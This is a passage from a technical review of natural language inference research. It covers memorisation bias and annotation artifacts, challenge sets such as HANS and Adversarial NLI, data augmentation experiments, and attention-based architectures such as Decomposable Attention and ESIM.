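Apple does not own Samsung, so remembered facts can't show whether *Apple owns Samsung* entails *Apple bought Samsung*. The model can instead be tested on true premises of the same form, such as *Google owns YouTube* and *Google owns Gmail*. Google bought YouTube but built Gmail itself, so a model answering from memory will accept *Google bought YouTube* and reject *Google bought Gmail*. Together, these answers indicate that owning does not entail buying. When testing whether buying entails owning, nearly every true premise would come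 with a true hypothesis. The model still judges each hypothesis by whether it remembers it, but over a sample of true premises, the share it accepts is a fair estimate of $P(H\mid P)$.

The method improved results for both GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. However, it requires asking the model several questions instead of one, and it needs a stock of true examples, which the model may not have for an unusual predicate.

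### Training on false statements

A more thorough remedy is to train the bias away with examples that can't be solved from memory. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built such examples from entailment graphs, which are collections of rules such as "if a person visited a place, the person went to that place". A program extracts the rules without human labels by finding predicates that news articles apply to the same people and places. The researchers then filled in random names of the right type. In one example, the false statement that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London entails the equally false statement that he died in London. The training set had 5,500 positive and 5,500 negative examples.

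Bias on the random-premise test is the rate at which a model accepted hypotheses it held to be true, minus the rate at which it accepted those it did not. The table also gives scores on Levy/Holt pairs with common names swapped in, where higher is better. The "step by step" columns show the untrained models when prompted with worked examples that include the reasoning.

| Model | Bias, untrained | Bias, step by step | Bias, trained | Score with common names, untrained | Score, step by step | Score, trained |
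|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 | 56.7 | 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 | 67.3 | 76.7 |

As the step-by-step columns show, reasoning aloud reduced the bias in every model but also made every model worse at the inferences. The bias score is a difference between two acceptance rates, which shrinks whenever a model accepts less of everything, so a lower score is an improvement only if the inferences improve too. Entailment-graph training did improve them, by 7 to 12 points on the renamed pairs. On the original Levy/Holt pairs the gains were smaller, from almost nothing for Llama-3-70B to seven points for Llama-3-8B, and scores on SNLI hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen SNLI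 in pretraining, which would inflate their starting scores.

Some of the improvement came from the other shortcut. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), by Cheng, Wang and Steedman, who had all worked on the entailment-graph study, measured how common the predicates were in that study's training data. In the positive examples, the hypothesis predicates were on average almost six times as frequent as the premise predicates. In the negative examples, the premise predicates were more than three times as frequent. MultiNLI has the same pattern, but the differences are only a few per cent. Crowd workers didn't write the entailment-graph data, so it had none of their annotation artifacts, but it still had a pattern that often reveals the label.

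They then split Levy/Holt by whether the more common predicate appeared where the label would suggest. On pairs that fit this pattern, entailment-graph training raised the three smaller models' scores by 7 to 18 points. On pairs that went against it, every model's score changed by less than three points, and two of the four fell. Renaming people and places leaves the predicates unchanged, so predicate frequency could also explain much of the gains on renamed pairs in the table above.

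Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation of why the shortcut helps. Among pairs of verbs in WordNet, the more general verb, such as *talk* compared with *whisper*, is about three times as frequent on average. A model that learns "the common verb follows from the rare one" has therefore learned a rough version of a true regularity, but it will make mistakes on entailments from a common predicate to a rarer one. The training also removed much of the models' reliance on memory, which is a real gain, but it did not teach them much about which predicates imply which.

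### Newer models

Most later tests use different materials, so their results can't be compared directly with those for GPT-3.5 and PaLM. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) examines reasoning from premises that contradict known facts. It concludes that neither counterfactual training examples nor special prompts have fully resolved the conflict between such premises and stored knowledge, especially when a conclusion takes several steps.

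*Math Natural Language Inference* comes closest to a random-premise test. It replaced the premise in all 279 of its pairs with one true but irrelevant statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four newer language models almost always gave the correct answer, "neutral", where earlier models had had problems. This is encouraging, but the test is easier than the Levy/Holt version. A theorem about adjoints is obviously unrelated to most hypotheses, whereas *George Bush resided in Texas* shares its names with the hypothesis and sounds relevant to it.

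Instructions also work better than they did on GPT-3.5. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions about what a person believes, where the truth of the belief should not matter. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims for all ten, by varying amounts. In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true, which nobody had asked them to do. Such failures look more like a misunderstanding of the task, which a clearer prompt can help correct, than an inability to ignore memorized facts.

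A model's own earlier answer can bias its reasoning much as a remembered fact can. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning with conclusions that hold by default but may need revising when new information arrives. GPT-5.1 updated correctly 93.5 percentage points more often when the new information fitted its earlier answer than when it didn't. One of Google's Gemma 4 models showed no measurable gap on the same kind of problem, and switching on extended reasoning nearly removed the gap for Qwen3-32B. In the entailment-graph study, by contrast, step-by-step prompts reduced bias but also lowered accuracy. The tasks and models differ, however, and Qwen3's extended reasoning is a built-in mode, while those prompts relied on a few worked examples.

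Syllogisms most cleanly separate whether a conclusion is believable from whether it follows from the premises. *All dogs are animals, some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown* has a true conclusion but is not a valid argument. SemEval, a yearly series of shared language-processing tests, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to language models' tendency to overrate the validity of arguments that agree with world knowledge. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) attributes this tendency to models encoding plausibility and validity as directions that lie close together in their internal vectors. Shifting a model's internal state along the plausibility direction changed its verdicts on validity, and the tendency was stronger in models whose two directions were more closely aligned. Vectors built to separate plausibility from validity reduced the tendency and improved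 accuracy.

In the SemEval task, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using a lookup table, rather than a language model, to judge validity. Their system used pattern matching and a language model to turn each syllogism into its logical form, then checked that form against a table of the 24 valid ones. It got a perfect score on the main subtask. Such a table is possible because syllogisms come in a small, fixed number of forms. For predicates like *owns* and *bought*, the closest equivalent is an entailment graph, whose rules a program has to estimate from news text.

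## Experiments that enlarge the labelled training data

Bowman and colleagues called for more data because their learning curve was still rising when the models trained on all of SNLI. Researchers have tried adding more pairs of the same kind, pairs from other sources, and pairs aimed at a known weakness. Most reported only overall accuracy, so readers often have to infer the effect on phrase-level and world-knowledge errors.

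### More pairs of the same kind

A model's score on its own training pairs helps show how much more data could improve its test score. As the training set grows, a model usually gets worse on the training pairs, because it can no longer memorise them, and better on new pairs, until the two scores meet. The feature classifier without features for particular words had already reached that point, with 49.4% on its training pairs and 50.4% on the test pairs, so more data would not have helped it. The LSTM scored 84.8% on its training pairs and 77.6% on the test pairs, so more captions of the same kind could probably have raised its test score, but not much beyond 85%. Bowman and colleagues took the small gap between the LSTM's two scores as a reason to try larger networks as well.

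The curve also can't show which errors disappear. Let $w_k$ be the share of test pairs that need inference of kind $k$, and $a_k(n)$ the model's accuracy on them after $n$ training pairs. Overall accuracy is the weighted average

$$A(n)=\sum_k w_k\,a_k(n).$$

Overall accuracy can rise with more training data even if the model makes as many knowledge errors as before. For example, if half of the pairs need background knowledge and the model gets 65% of them right at every training set size, an improvement from 75% to 95% on the other half raises overall accuracy from 70% to 80%. Overall accuracy would level off only near 82.5%, when the model got every pair in the other half right.

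With only 100 training pairs, the feature classifier already beat the version without word features. Its strongest features were links such as *playing* to *outside* and *a banana* to *person eating*. These are sound guesses about photos, and a larger corpus supplies more of them. This suggests that the gains from more data come one association at a time, which fits the later finding that ESIM handled a pair of contrasting words well after about five examples.

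### Labels that show in the hypothesis

Some of what a model learns from SNLI does not depend on the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres from the training data and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

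To find the clues, they measured how strongly each word $w$ goes with each label $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. Adding 100 to every count kept rare words from dominating the ranking. General words such as *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors* are more common in entailed hypotheses. Neutral hypotheses more often add details that the premise leaves out, such as *tall*, *sad* or a purpose. Contradictions more often contain *nobody*, *no* and *sleeping*, the last because someone asleep is not doing whatever the premise describes. *Cat* is also more common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

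The task seems to have produced these habits. Workers had to write quickly, and the dog example in their instructions already contained *animals outdoors* and the purpose *to catch a stick*. Length is also a clue to the label, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers just deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

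Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into Easy ones, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, trained on SNLI, scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard ones. On MultiNLI the scores were 86.2% and 59.3%. Wrong or doubtful labels may explain some of the gap, because pairs with such labels would also tend to land in the Hard group. But a model that did not use the clues the classifier relied on would be unlikely to show gaps this large.

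More pairs from the same kind of worker under the same instructions would carry the same clues, so part of any further rise in SNLI's learning curve would come from models learning those clues better. Deleting the Easy pairs from the training set would not obviously fix this either. If every contradiction containing *no* is removed, the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a clue that a pair is not a contradiction. Some clues also reflect real knowledge, since *animal* does follow from *dog*. The split into Easy and Hard does not measure phrase-level inference or background knowledge as such, since both can appear in either group.

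### Pairs from other sources

Bowman and colleagues were the first to test whether training on SNLI carries over to another data set. They used SICK, whose sentences also describe everyday scenes but whose pairs come from a partly automatic procedure. Their LSTM scored 46.7% on SICK after training on SNLI alone. Trained only on SICK's 4,500 pairs, it memorised the training set completely and scored 71.3%. Trained on SNLI and then on SICK, it scored 80.8%, close to the 84% at which human annotators agree. The same procedure failed on RTE-3, an older entailment challenge with only 800 training examples.

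The jump from 46.7% to 80.8% partly reflects a difference in labelling conventions. The SNLI model labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, which is what the same-event assumption would produce. The 9.5-point gain over training on SICK alone is better evidence that the model learned something general about English from SNLI. Without a breakdown by kind of inference, it is unclear whether that was word meaning, grammar or facts about scenes.

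Adding one large corpus to another helped much less. Williams, Nangia and Bowman trained three models on MultiNLI with and without SNLI. When they included SNLI, they drew a random 15% of it, about 82,500 pairs, for each pass through the data, so that captions would be roughly as common as each of the other genres.

| Model | MultiNLI test, trained on MultiNLI | MultiNLI test, SNLI added | SNLI test, trained on SNLI | SNLI test, trained on both |
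|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 64.8% | 65.2% | 80.6% | 74.7% |
| Two-way LSTM | 66.9% | 67.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% | 79.7% |

The MultiNLI scores are for 10,000 pairs from the genres in the training data, so their standard error is about half a point, and gains of 0.1 to 0.6 points are too small to distinguish from no gain. Models trained on the mixture scored six or seven points lower on SNLI than models trained on SNLI alone. Training on SNLI's captions seems to prepare models poorly for other kinds of English. In a separate experiment with the sum-of-words model, training on SNLI gave worse results on every MultiNLI genre than training on any single MultiNLI genre.

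Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, extended the comparison to six models, including the pretrained transformer BERT. The table shows four of them, with the training corpus before the arrow and the test corpus after it.

| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | SNLI → SICK | Both → SICK |
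|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM | 86.1% | 55.7% | 73.1% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| BERT | 90.4% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 56.9% | 59.1% |

Across all their experiments, accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when the test pairs came from a different corpus. They measured each fall from the model's score on the corpus it was trained on, which understates the loss from MultiNLI to SNLI because SNLI is the easier corpus. BERT trained on MultiNLI lost only 3.6 points by this measure when tested on SNLI, but it scored ten points lower on those pairs than BERT trained on SNLI, which reached 90.4%.

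Adding MultiNLI's 392,702 pairs to the SNLI training data changed accuracy on SICK by about two points at most, whereas in 2015 a few thousand SICK pairs had raised an LSTM's accuracy by 34 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute much of the failure to generalise to SICK to its definition of contradiction, which is closer to the logical one. In one pair, a young child runs over fallen leaves in the premise and lies on a leaf-covered gravel road in the hypothesis. SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT trained on SNLI labelled it a contradiction.

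They also list some randomly chosen errors without sorting or counting them. A few are plainly errors about phrases. BERT found a contradiction between a man *being knocked off of a horse* and someone *falling off a horse*, which is similar to the deli error of 2015. A sentence encoder trained on MultiNLI answered "neutral" for a woman playing *a guitar which is electric* and playing *an electric guitar*. Such errors persisted after a change of architecture and the addition of hundreds of thousands of pairs, but the list doesn't show whether they became rarer.

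### Word order and the HANS test

Researchers need to identify a weakness precisely before they can design data to address it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI rely on three shortcuts, and built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), around sentence pairs where each shortcut fails.

| Shortcut | Assumption | Pair on which it fails |
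|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | *The doctor was paid by the actor* / *The doctor paid the actor* |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | *The doctor near the actor danced* / *The actor danced* |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | *If the artist slept, the actor ran* / *The artist slept* |

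MultiNLI has few examples that would discourage a model from predicting entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In its training set, 2,158 such pairs are labelled entailment and only 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis drops, so a model can handle them by learning a separate rule about *not*. That leaves 128 of nearly 400,000 pairs from which it could learn that word order matters.

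HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible. They left out pairs like *The student read the book* and *The book read the student*, which a model could settle by knowing that books don't read. HANS therefore tests whether a model understands how words combine, as in the soup bowl and bitten dog examples, with almost no help or hindrance from world knowledge.

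The models tested were Decomposable Attention, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which encodes each sentence along its grammatical tree. All four nearly always answered "entailment", and on examples where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as *The doctor saw the lawyer* and *The lawyer saw the doctor*. On a sample of the examples, people recruited online scored 76% and three linguists scored 97%. The online workers were about equally accurate on both labels, so their mistakes don't seem to come from favouring "entailment" as the models did.

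McCoy and colleagues then retrained each model with 30,000 added examples built from the same templates, equal to about 8% of MultiNLI's training set. All the models except Decomposable Attention, which cannot use word order, then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed (84.1% before, 84.4% after), but SPINN's fell by three points and Decomposable Attention's by six.

### Whether the repair spreads

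A model could have passed the second test by memorising 30 templates, so McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from the added examples and tested on those. BERT did well on withheld sentences that open with an adverb such as *certainly* or *probably*, which support different conclusions. It scored 0% on withheld passives that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added examples included many passives that do not. BERT also improved on another group's test of comparisons such as *the cat is not more nasty than the dog*, dramatically for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

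*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) reports a cleaner experiment, which adds examples of a single construction and tests BERT on the others. It compares two explanations of BERT's failure. If pretraining had not given BERT the necessary information about grammar, BERT would have to learn each construction separately, from many examples. If BERT had the information but did not need it to do well on MultiNLI, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on the rest as well.

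Min et al. (2020) swapped the subject and object of sentences from MultiNLI to make new training pairs. For example, they paired *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* with the hypothesis *16 El Grecos contain this small collection* and labelled it as not entailed. Some of these labels are wrong, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and trained BERT 15 times with each number. With the largest set, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, and accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. BERT also improved on several constructions that the added pairs did not contain.

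| HANS pairs where the shortcut fails | Without added pairs | With swapped pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase (*The judge behind the manager saw the doctors*) | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause (*The actors called the banker who the tourists saw*) | 33% | 83% |
| Clause after a verb (*The managers heard the secretary resigned*) | 2% | 50% |
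| Passive (*The senators were helped by the managers*) | 1% | 13% |

Adding 101 pairs raised accuracy on plain swaps only to 53%, but 405 were enough to reach 100%. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels had no effect. The results on relative clauses and prepositional phrases support the view that BERT already represented the grammar but had not learned to use it. Passives were an exception, since adding passive sentences left accuracy on them at 1%. Min and colleagues added at most 1,215 pairs, though, and a much larger set might have worked. The added data also made BERT less accurate on pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer.

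This is the best evidence that added data can fix a phrase-level error, and the amount needed was tiny compared with the half million pairs in SNLI. But the error it fixed concerns who did what to whom, and HANS does not test whether placing an order amounts to buying something.

### Variation between training runs

A single training run can give a misleading result in experiments like these. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI's development pairs always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all the overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, accuracy averaged 28% and ranged from 5% to 55%.

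The 0% that McCoy and colleagues had reported earlier for BERT on swaps was thus one draw from a wide distribution. The 73% that Min and colleagues reached is less likely to be due to chance, because it lies above the best of the 100 ordinary runs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which draws on later work with the same 100 models, reports that the runs that used syntax and those that used overlap lie in separate basins, or low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Both solutions score similarly on MultiNLI, so which one a run reaches depends on chance.

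All 100 runs also mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 development pairs, about a third of the errors that any one run made, so these errors don't depend on chance. Some of these pairs have doubtful labels. Others require world knowledge, such as that a forearm is longer than a couple of inches, or that nodding is not shaking one's head from side to side. At least one looks like pure paraphrase, since no run labelled *Clearly, yes* as entailing *Obviously, the answer is yes*. McCoy and colleagues give examples but no counts, so the share of each kind is unknown.

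### Small doses of a challenge set

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, use added data to diagnose why a model fails a challenge set. They train the model further on a small sample from that set, then test it again on both the original and the challenge data. If it now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked examples of the phenomenon being tested. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the score on the original data drops, the two data sets conflict in some way, for instance because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

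*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) fine-tuned ESIM and Decomposable Attention on small samples from some of the test sets in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), which had analysed the errors of NLI models and generated large test sets for the most common kinds. One set appends *and true is true* to the hypothesis, which changes the word overlap but not the meaning. Another appends *and false is not true*, which adds a negation. On both sets, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between ESIM's accuracy there and its accuracy on the original test set. Fine-tuning on misspelled words barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter.

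The arithmetic set contains pairs like *Tim has 350 pounds of cement* and *Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement*. Training on a hundred of its examples closed ESIM's whole performance gap, but the model had evidently learned patterns in the set rather than how to compare numbers. *More than* or *less than* appears in 35% of the hypotheses, and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules score over 80% on the set. ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI also fell substantially after this training.

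Liu and colleagues point out that the method is also uninformative when one label dominates, because a model can adapt by always giving that label. It therefore can't be used on the one-word replacement test of background knowledge, where most pairs are contradictions. None of the five stress tests they used isolates the meaning of a phrase or a fact about events.

### Adversarial NLI

HANS targets a weakness that its builders had already guessed, whereas Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people search for weaknesses. A worker saw a short passage, usually from Wikipedia, and a label such as contradiction, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label. A model then judged the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities for the three labels. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to five times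 in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each pair the model got wrong, and a third broke ties.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on all the data so far. The first round used BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second used RoBERTa, with FEVER and the first round's pairs added to the training data, and the third added the second round's pairs. From the second round on, workers faced several models trained from different random seeds, so that they couldn't exploit the quirks of one. Verified errors fell from 18% of attempts in the first round to about 8% and 9% in the next two. The three rounds produced 162,865 training pairs, including many that the model had got right. The test sets contain only verified errors.

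The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on different data. Guessing scores about 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with FEVER and Adversarial NLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI, hypotheses only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 62.0% |
| All four corpora, hypotheses only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 60.2% |

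Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MultiNLI with an equal number of adversarial pairs. Accuracy on the first round's development pairs rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, while SNLI and MultiNLI scores barely changed. Because the total amount of training data stayed the same, the gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

The hypothesis-only results make the gains in rounds 2 and 3 hard to interpret. A model that never saw the passage reached 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds, within about three points of a model that did. The passage clearly helped only in round 1. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are so hard that the best models can't beat a guess from the hypothesis. The figures also suggest that much of RoBERTa's gain in rounds 2 and 3 came from learning patterns in how the workers wrote hypotheses.

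Results on the stress tests are mixed too. With Adversarial NLI in the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on arithmetic and by four to five points on antonyms. It barely moved on added negations, and it fell slightly on the *true is true* set. The arithmetic gain fits what the workers did. Numbers and quantities figured in 38% of the first round's development pairs and in 17% or fewer of the third's, as if workers had stopped trying a trick that no longer worked. (The third round also drew on new kinds of text, which may explain some of the change.)

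The data include pairs that test phrases and pairs that test world knowledge. One first-round premise says that a Mexican journalist was assassinated, and the hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste to" him. The model answered "neutral", and the worker guessed that it had not recognised the phrase. More than half of the pairs in each round also need reasoning from outside facts, but these counts don't measure which errors training fixed. The hand-tagged scores of Williams, Thrush and Kiela are better evidence, since later models did better on an earlier round's reasoning pairs after training on that round's data. But workers had kept only pairs that the earlier model got wrong, so some of that improvement would have occurred with any new model.

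### Pairs written by language models

Language models can now write training pairs far more cheaply than crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, asked whether these pairs have the same artifacts as crowd-written ones. They gave several models nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with the label for 94.3% of GPT-4's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, whose labels they agreed with only 77% of the time. Every model was least accurate on entailments, and even GPT-4 got only 84% of them right.

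The labels of these synthetic pairs were much easier to guess without the premise than SNLI's were. A BERT classifier trained on the hypotheses alone scored between 86% and 96% on the three synthetic sets and 72% on SNLI. A simpler classifier with only ten words as features passed 60% on each synthetic set, but on SNLI it did barely better than always guessing the most common label. GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by describing people swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times. The word *swimming* appears in roughly a third of its contradictions.

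The design of the experiment probably encouraged this repetition. Each caption was given to a model in a separate request, without its earlier answers, while SNLI's workers were warned against reusing sentences. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt. They did not train models on the full pairs, so the study does not show how much the clues would harm an entailment model. It also did not measure errors on phrases or background knowledge.

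Their figures apply to raw output, whereas most published datasets of this kind go through quality control by people, statistical filters or another model. People did this for WANLI, a 2022 NLI corpus produced by crowd workers and a language model, and its artifacts may well be milder. Pairs generated by program also have artifacts, as the telltale predicate frequencies in the entailment-graph examples showed.

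## Experiments that change the architecture

Bowman and colleagues thought that errors like the deli pair called for more attention to how phrases combine, and errors like the soup bowl for a model with explicit information about sentence structure. To test such ideas, researchers kept the labelled pairs the same and changed the model. Most used SNLI, where new designs raised accuracy from the 2015 LSTM's 77.6% to about 88% in little more than a year.

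### How a model aligns words

The most accurate attention model of Rocktäschel and colleagues, at 83.5%, computes new weights over the premise for each hypothesis word. Let $y_i$ be the vector that the premise LSTM produces at its $i$th word, and $h_t$ the vector that the hypothesis LSTM produces at word $t$. The model scores every premise word against $h_t$ and converts the scores into weights:

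$$s_{ti}=v^{T}\tanh(A\,y_i+B\,h_t+C\,r_{t-1}),\qquad \alpha_{ti}=\frac{\exp(s_{ti})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{tk})}.$$

The model learns the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ and the vector $v$ in training. With these weights and another learned matrix, $D$, it builds a summary of the premise for this particular hypothesis word:

$$r_t=\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\,y_i+\tanh(D\,r_{t-1}).$$

The previous word's summary, $r_{t-1}$, appears in both formulas, so the model has a record of what it attended to for that word. After the last word, the classifier receives a combination of the final summary and the final hypothesis vector.

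More than half of the 5.9-point gain over the 2015 LSTM came before attention was added. Reading the hypothesis with the premise already in memory raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.9%. That step changed more than the architecture, because Rocktäschel and colleagues also used different pretrained word vectors and kept them fixed during training, which they suspect reduced overfitting. An LSTM without attention but with about as many parameters as the attention models reached 81.4%, so attention added about two points.

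The weights often look sensible. The model linked *trashcan* to *garbage can*, and *snow* to *outside*. When two sentences were unrelated, the weights fell on function words. But these examples were hand-picked from ten random draws. The classifier also receives the final hypothesis vector directly, so it may not have relied on the alignment.

### Alignment without word order

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, removed the LSTMs altogether. Their model, the Decomposable Attention of the earlier sections, represents each word by its vector alone. Let $a_i$ be the vector of the $i$th premise word and $b_j$ that of the $j$th hypothesis word. A small network $F$ transforms each vector, and the match between two words is

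$$e_{ij}=F(a_i)^T F(b_j).$$

For each hypothesis word, the model then mixes the premise words in proportion to how well they match:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})},\qquad c_j=\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i.$$

It does the same in the other direction. A second network $G$ compares each word with its mixture, giving a vector $G([b_j,c_j])$. The model adds up these vectors for each sentence and passes the two sums to a classifier. Since the order of the vectors doesn't affect their sum, shuffling the words of either sentence would not change the answer.

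This model scored 86.3% on SNLI with 382,000 parameters, not counting word vectors. An LSTM model with the same score had 3.4 million. Another version of the model scored the better-known 86.8%. It first mixes each word with others in its own sentence, weighted partly by distance, so it uses a little word order.

The 2015 sum-of-words model also ignored word order and scored 75.3%. Most of the 11-point difference presumably comes from letting the model compare the words of the two sentences directly. One of the largest gains from a new architecture on SNLI therefore came without modeling how words combine into phrases.

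The drawback appears in individual sentence pairs. The model predicted that a premise about horses pulling a carriage with people and a dog inside entailed that horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog. It also predicted that fans watching a band entailed the band watching the fans play. But so did three other models, including two that used word order, an LSTM with attention and SPINN, the encoder that follows the grammatical tree.

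ESIM puts word order back. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, run a two-way LSTM over each sentence before aligning them, so the vector for each word reflects the words around it. The alignment formula is the same, except that the match is a plain product of the two vectors, without $F$. For each word vector $\bar a$ and its mixture $\tilde a$, ESIM then forms

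$$m=[\bar a;\ \tilde a;\ \bar a-\tilde a;\ \bar a\odot\tilde a],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The difference and the product are there to make mismatches easier to detect. A second two-way LSTM reads these comparisons in order, and the classifier receives their averages and maximums.

ESIM scored 88.0%, and removing any one of three parts lowered the score by less than two points. It scored 86.3% without the first LSTM, 87.3% without the second, and 87.0% without the difference and product.

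### The deli pair, word by word

The formula for $c_j$ can be worked through on the deli pair. Take only the content words of the premise, *male*, *placing*, *order* and *deli*, and suppose the model has learned the scores below for two hypothesis words. (The scores are invented for illustration.)

| Premise word | Score with *buying* | Weight | Score with *sandwich* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
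| *male* | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| *placing* | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.08 |
| *order* | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.22 |
| *deli* | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.61 |

For *buying*, the denominator is $e^0+e^1+e^2+e^0\approx 12.1$, so the weight on *order* is $e^2/12.1\approx 0.61$. The mixture for *buying* is therefore 61% *order*, 22% *placing* and about 8% each of the other two words, which is a reasonable alignment. The network $G$ then compares *buying* with this mixture.

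Neither *placing* nor *order* alone implies buying, since a person can place a vase on a table and an order can be a command. The phrase *placing an order* comes close to buying, but the mixture does not represent the fact that the order is what the man placed. If *cancelling* replaced *placing* in the premise and received the same score, only 22% of the mixture would change, although the man would no longer be buying anything. For *sandwich*, the model has to compare a sandwich with a blend of a deli and an order, which could easily look like a mismatch.

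The inference is still possible, because the mixture contains both *placing* and *order*, and $G$ could learn from enough examples that such a mixture is associated with buying. ESIM should be better able to learn this, since its vector for *order* already reflects the preceding words *placing an*. But alignment only selects which words to compare. The model must get the relationship between the phrases from the training labels or the pretrained vectors.

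### Models that follow a parse tree

A model can also build phrases explicitly. A parser first divides a sentence into nested units, such as *an order* inside *placing an order*. A tree-LSTM then works up from the words, combining the vectors of the two parts below each node until one vector covers the whole sentence. A separate gate for each part controls how much of it to keep. Chen and colleagues aligned every node of one tree with every node of the other, so a phrase in the hypothesis could match a phrase in the premise. This is close to what Bowman and colleagues had asked for.

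The table shows how much it helped. The first two models encode each sentence separately, and the others align them.

| Model | Accuracy on SNLI test pairs |
|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | 80.6% |
| SPINN, an encoder that follows the parse tree | 83.2% |
| Parse-tree model with alignment | 87.8% |
| ESIM | 88.0% |
| ESIM averaged with a tree model that ignores grammar | 88.2% |
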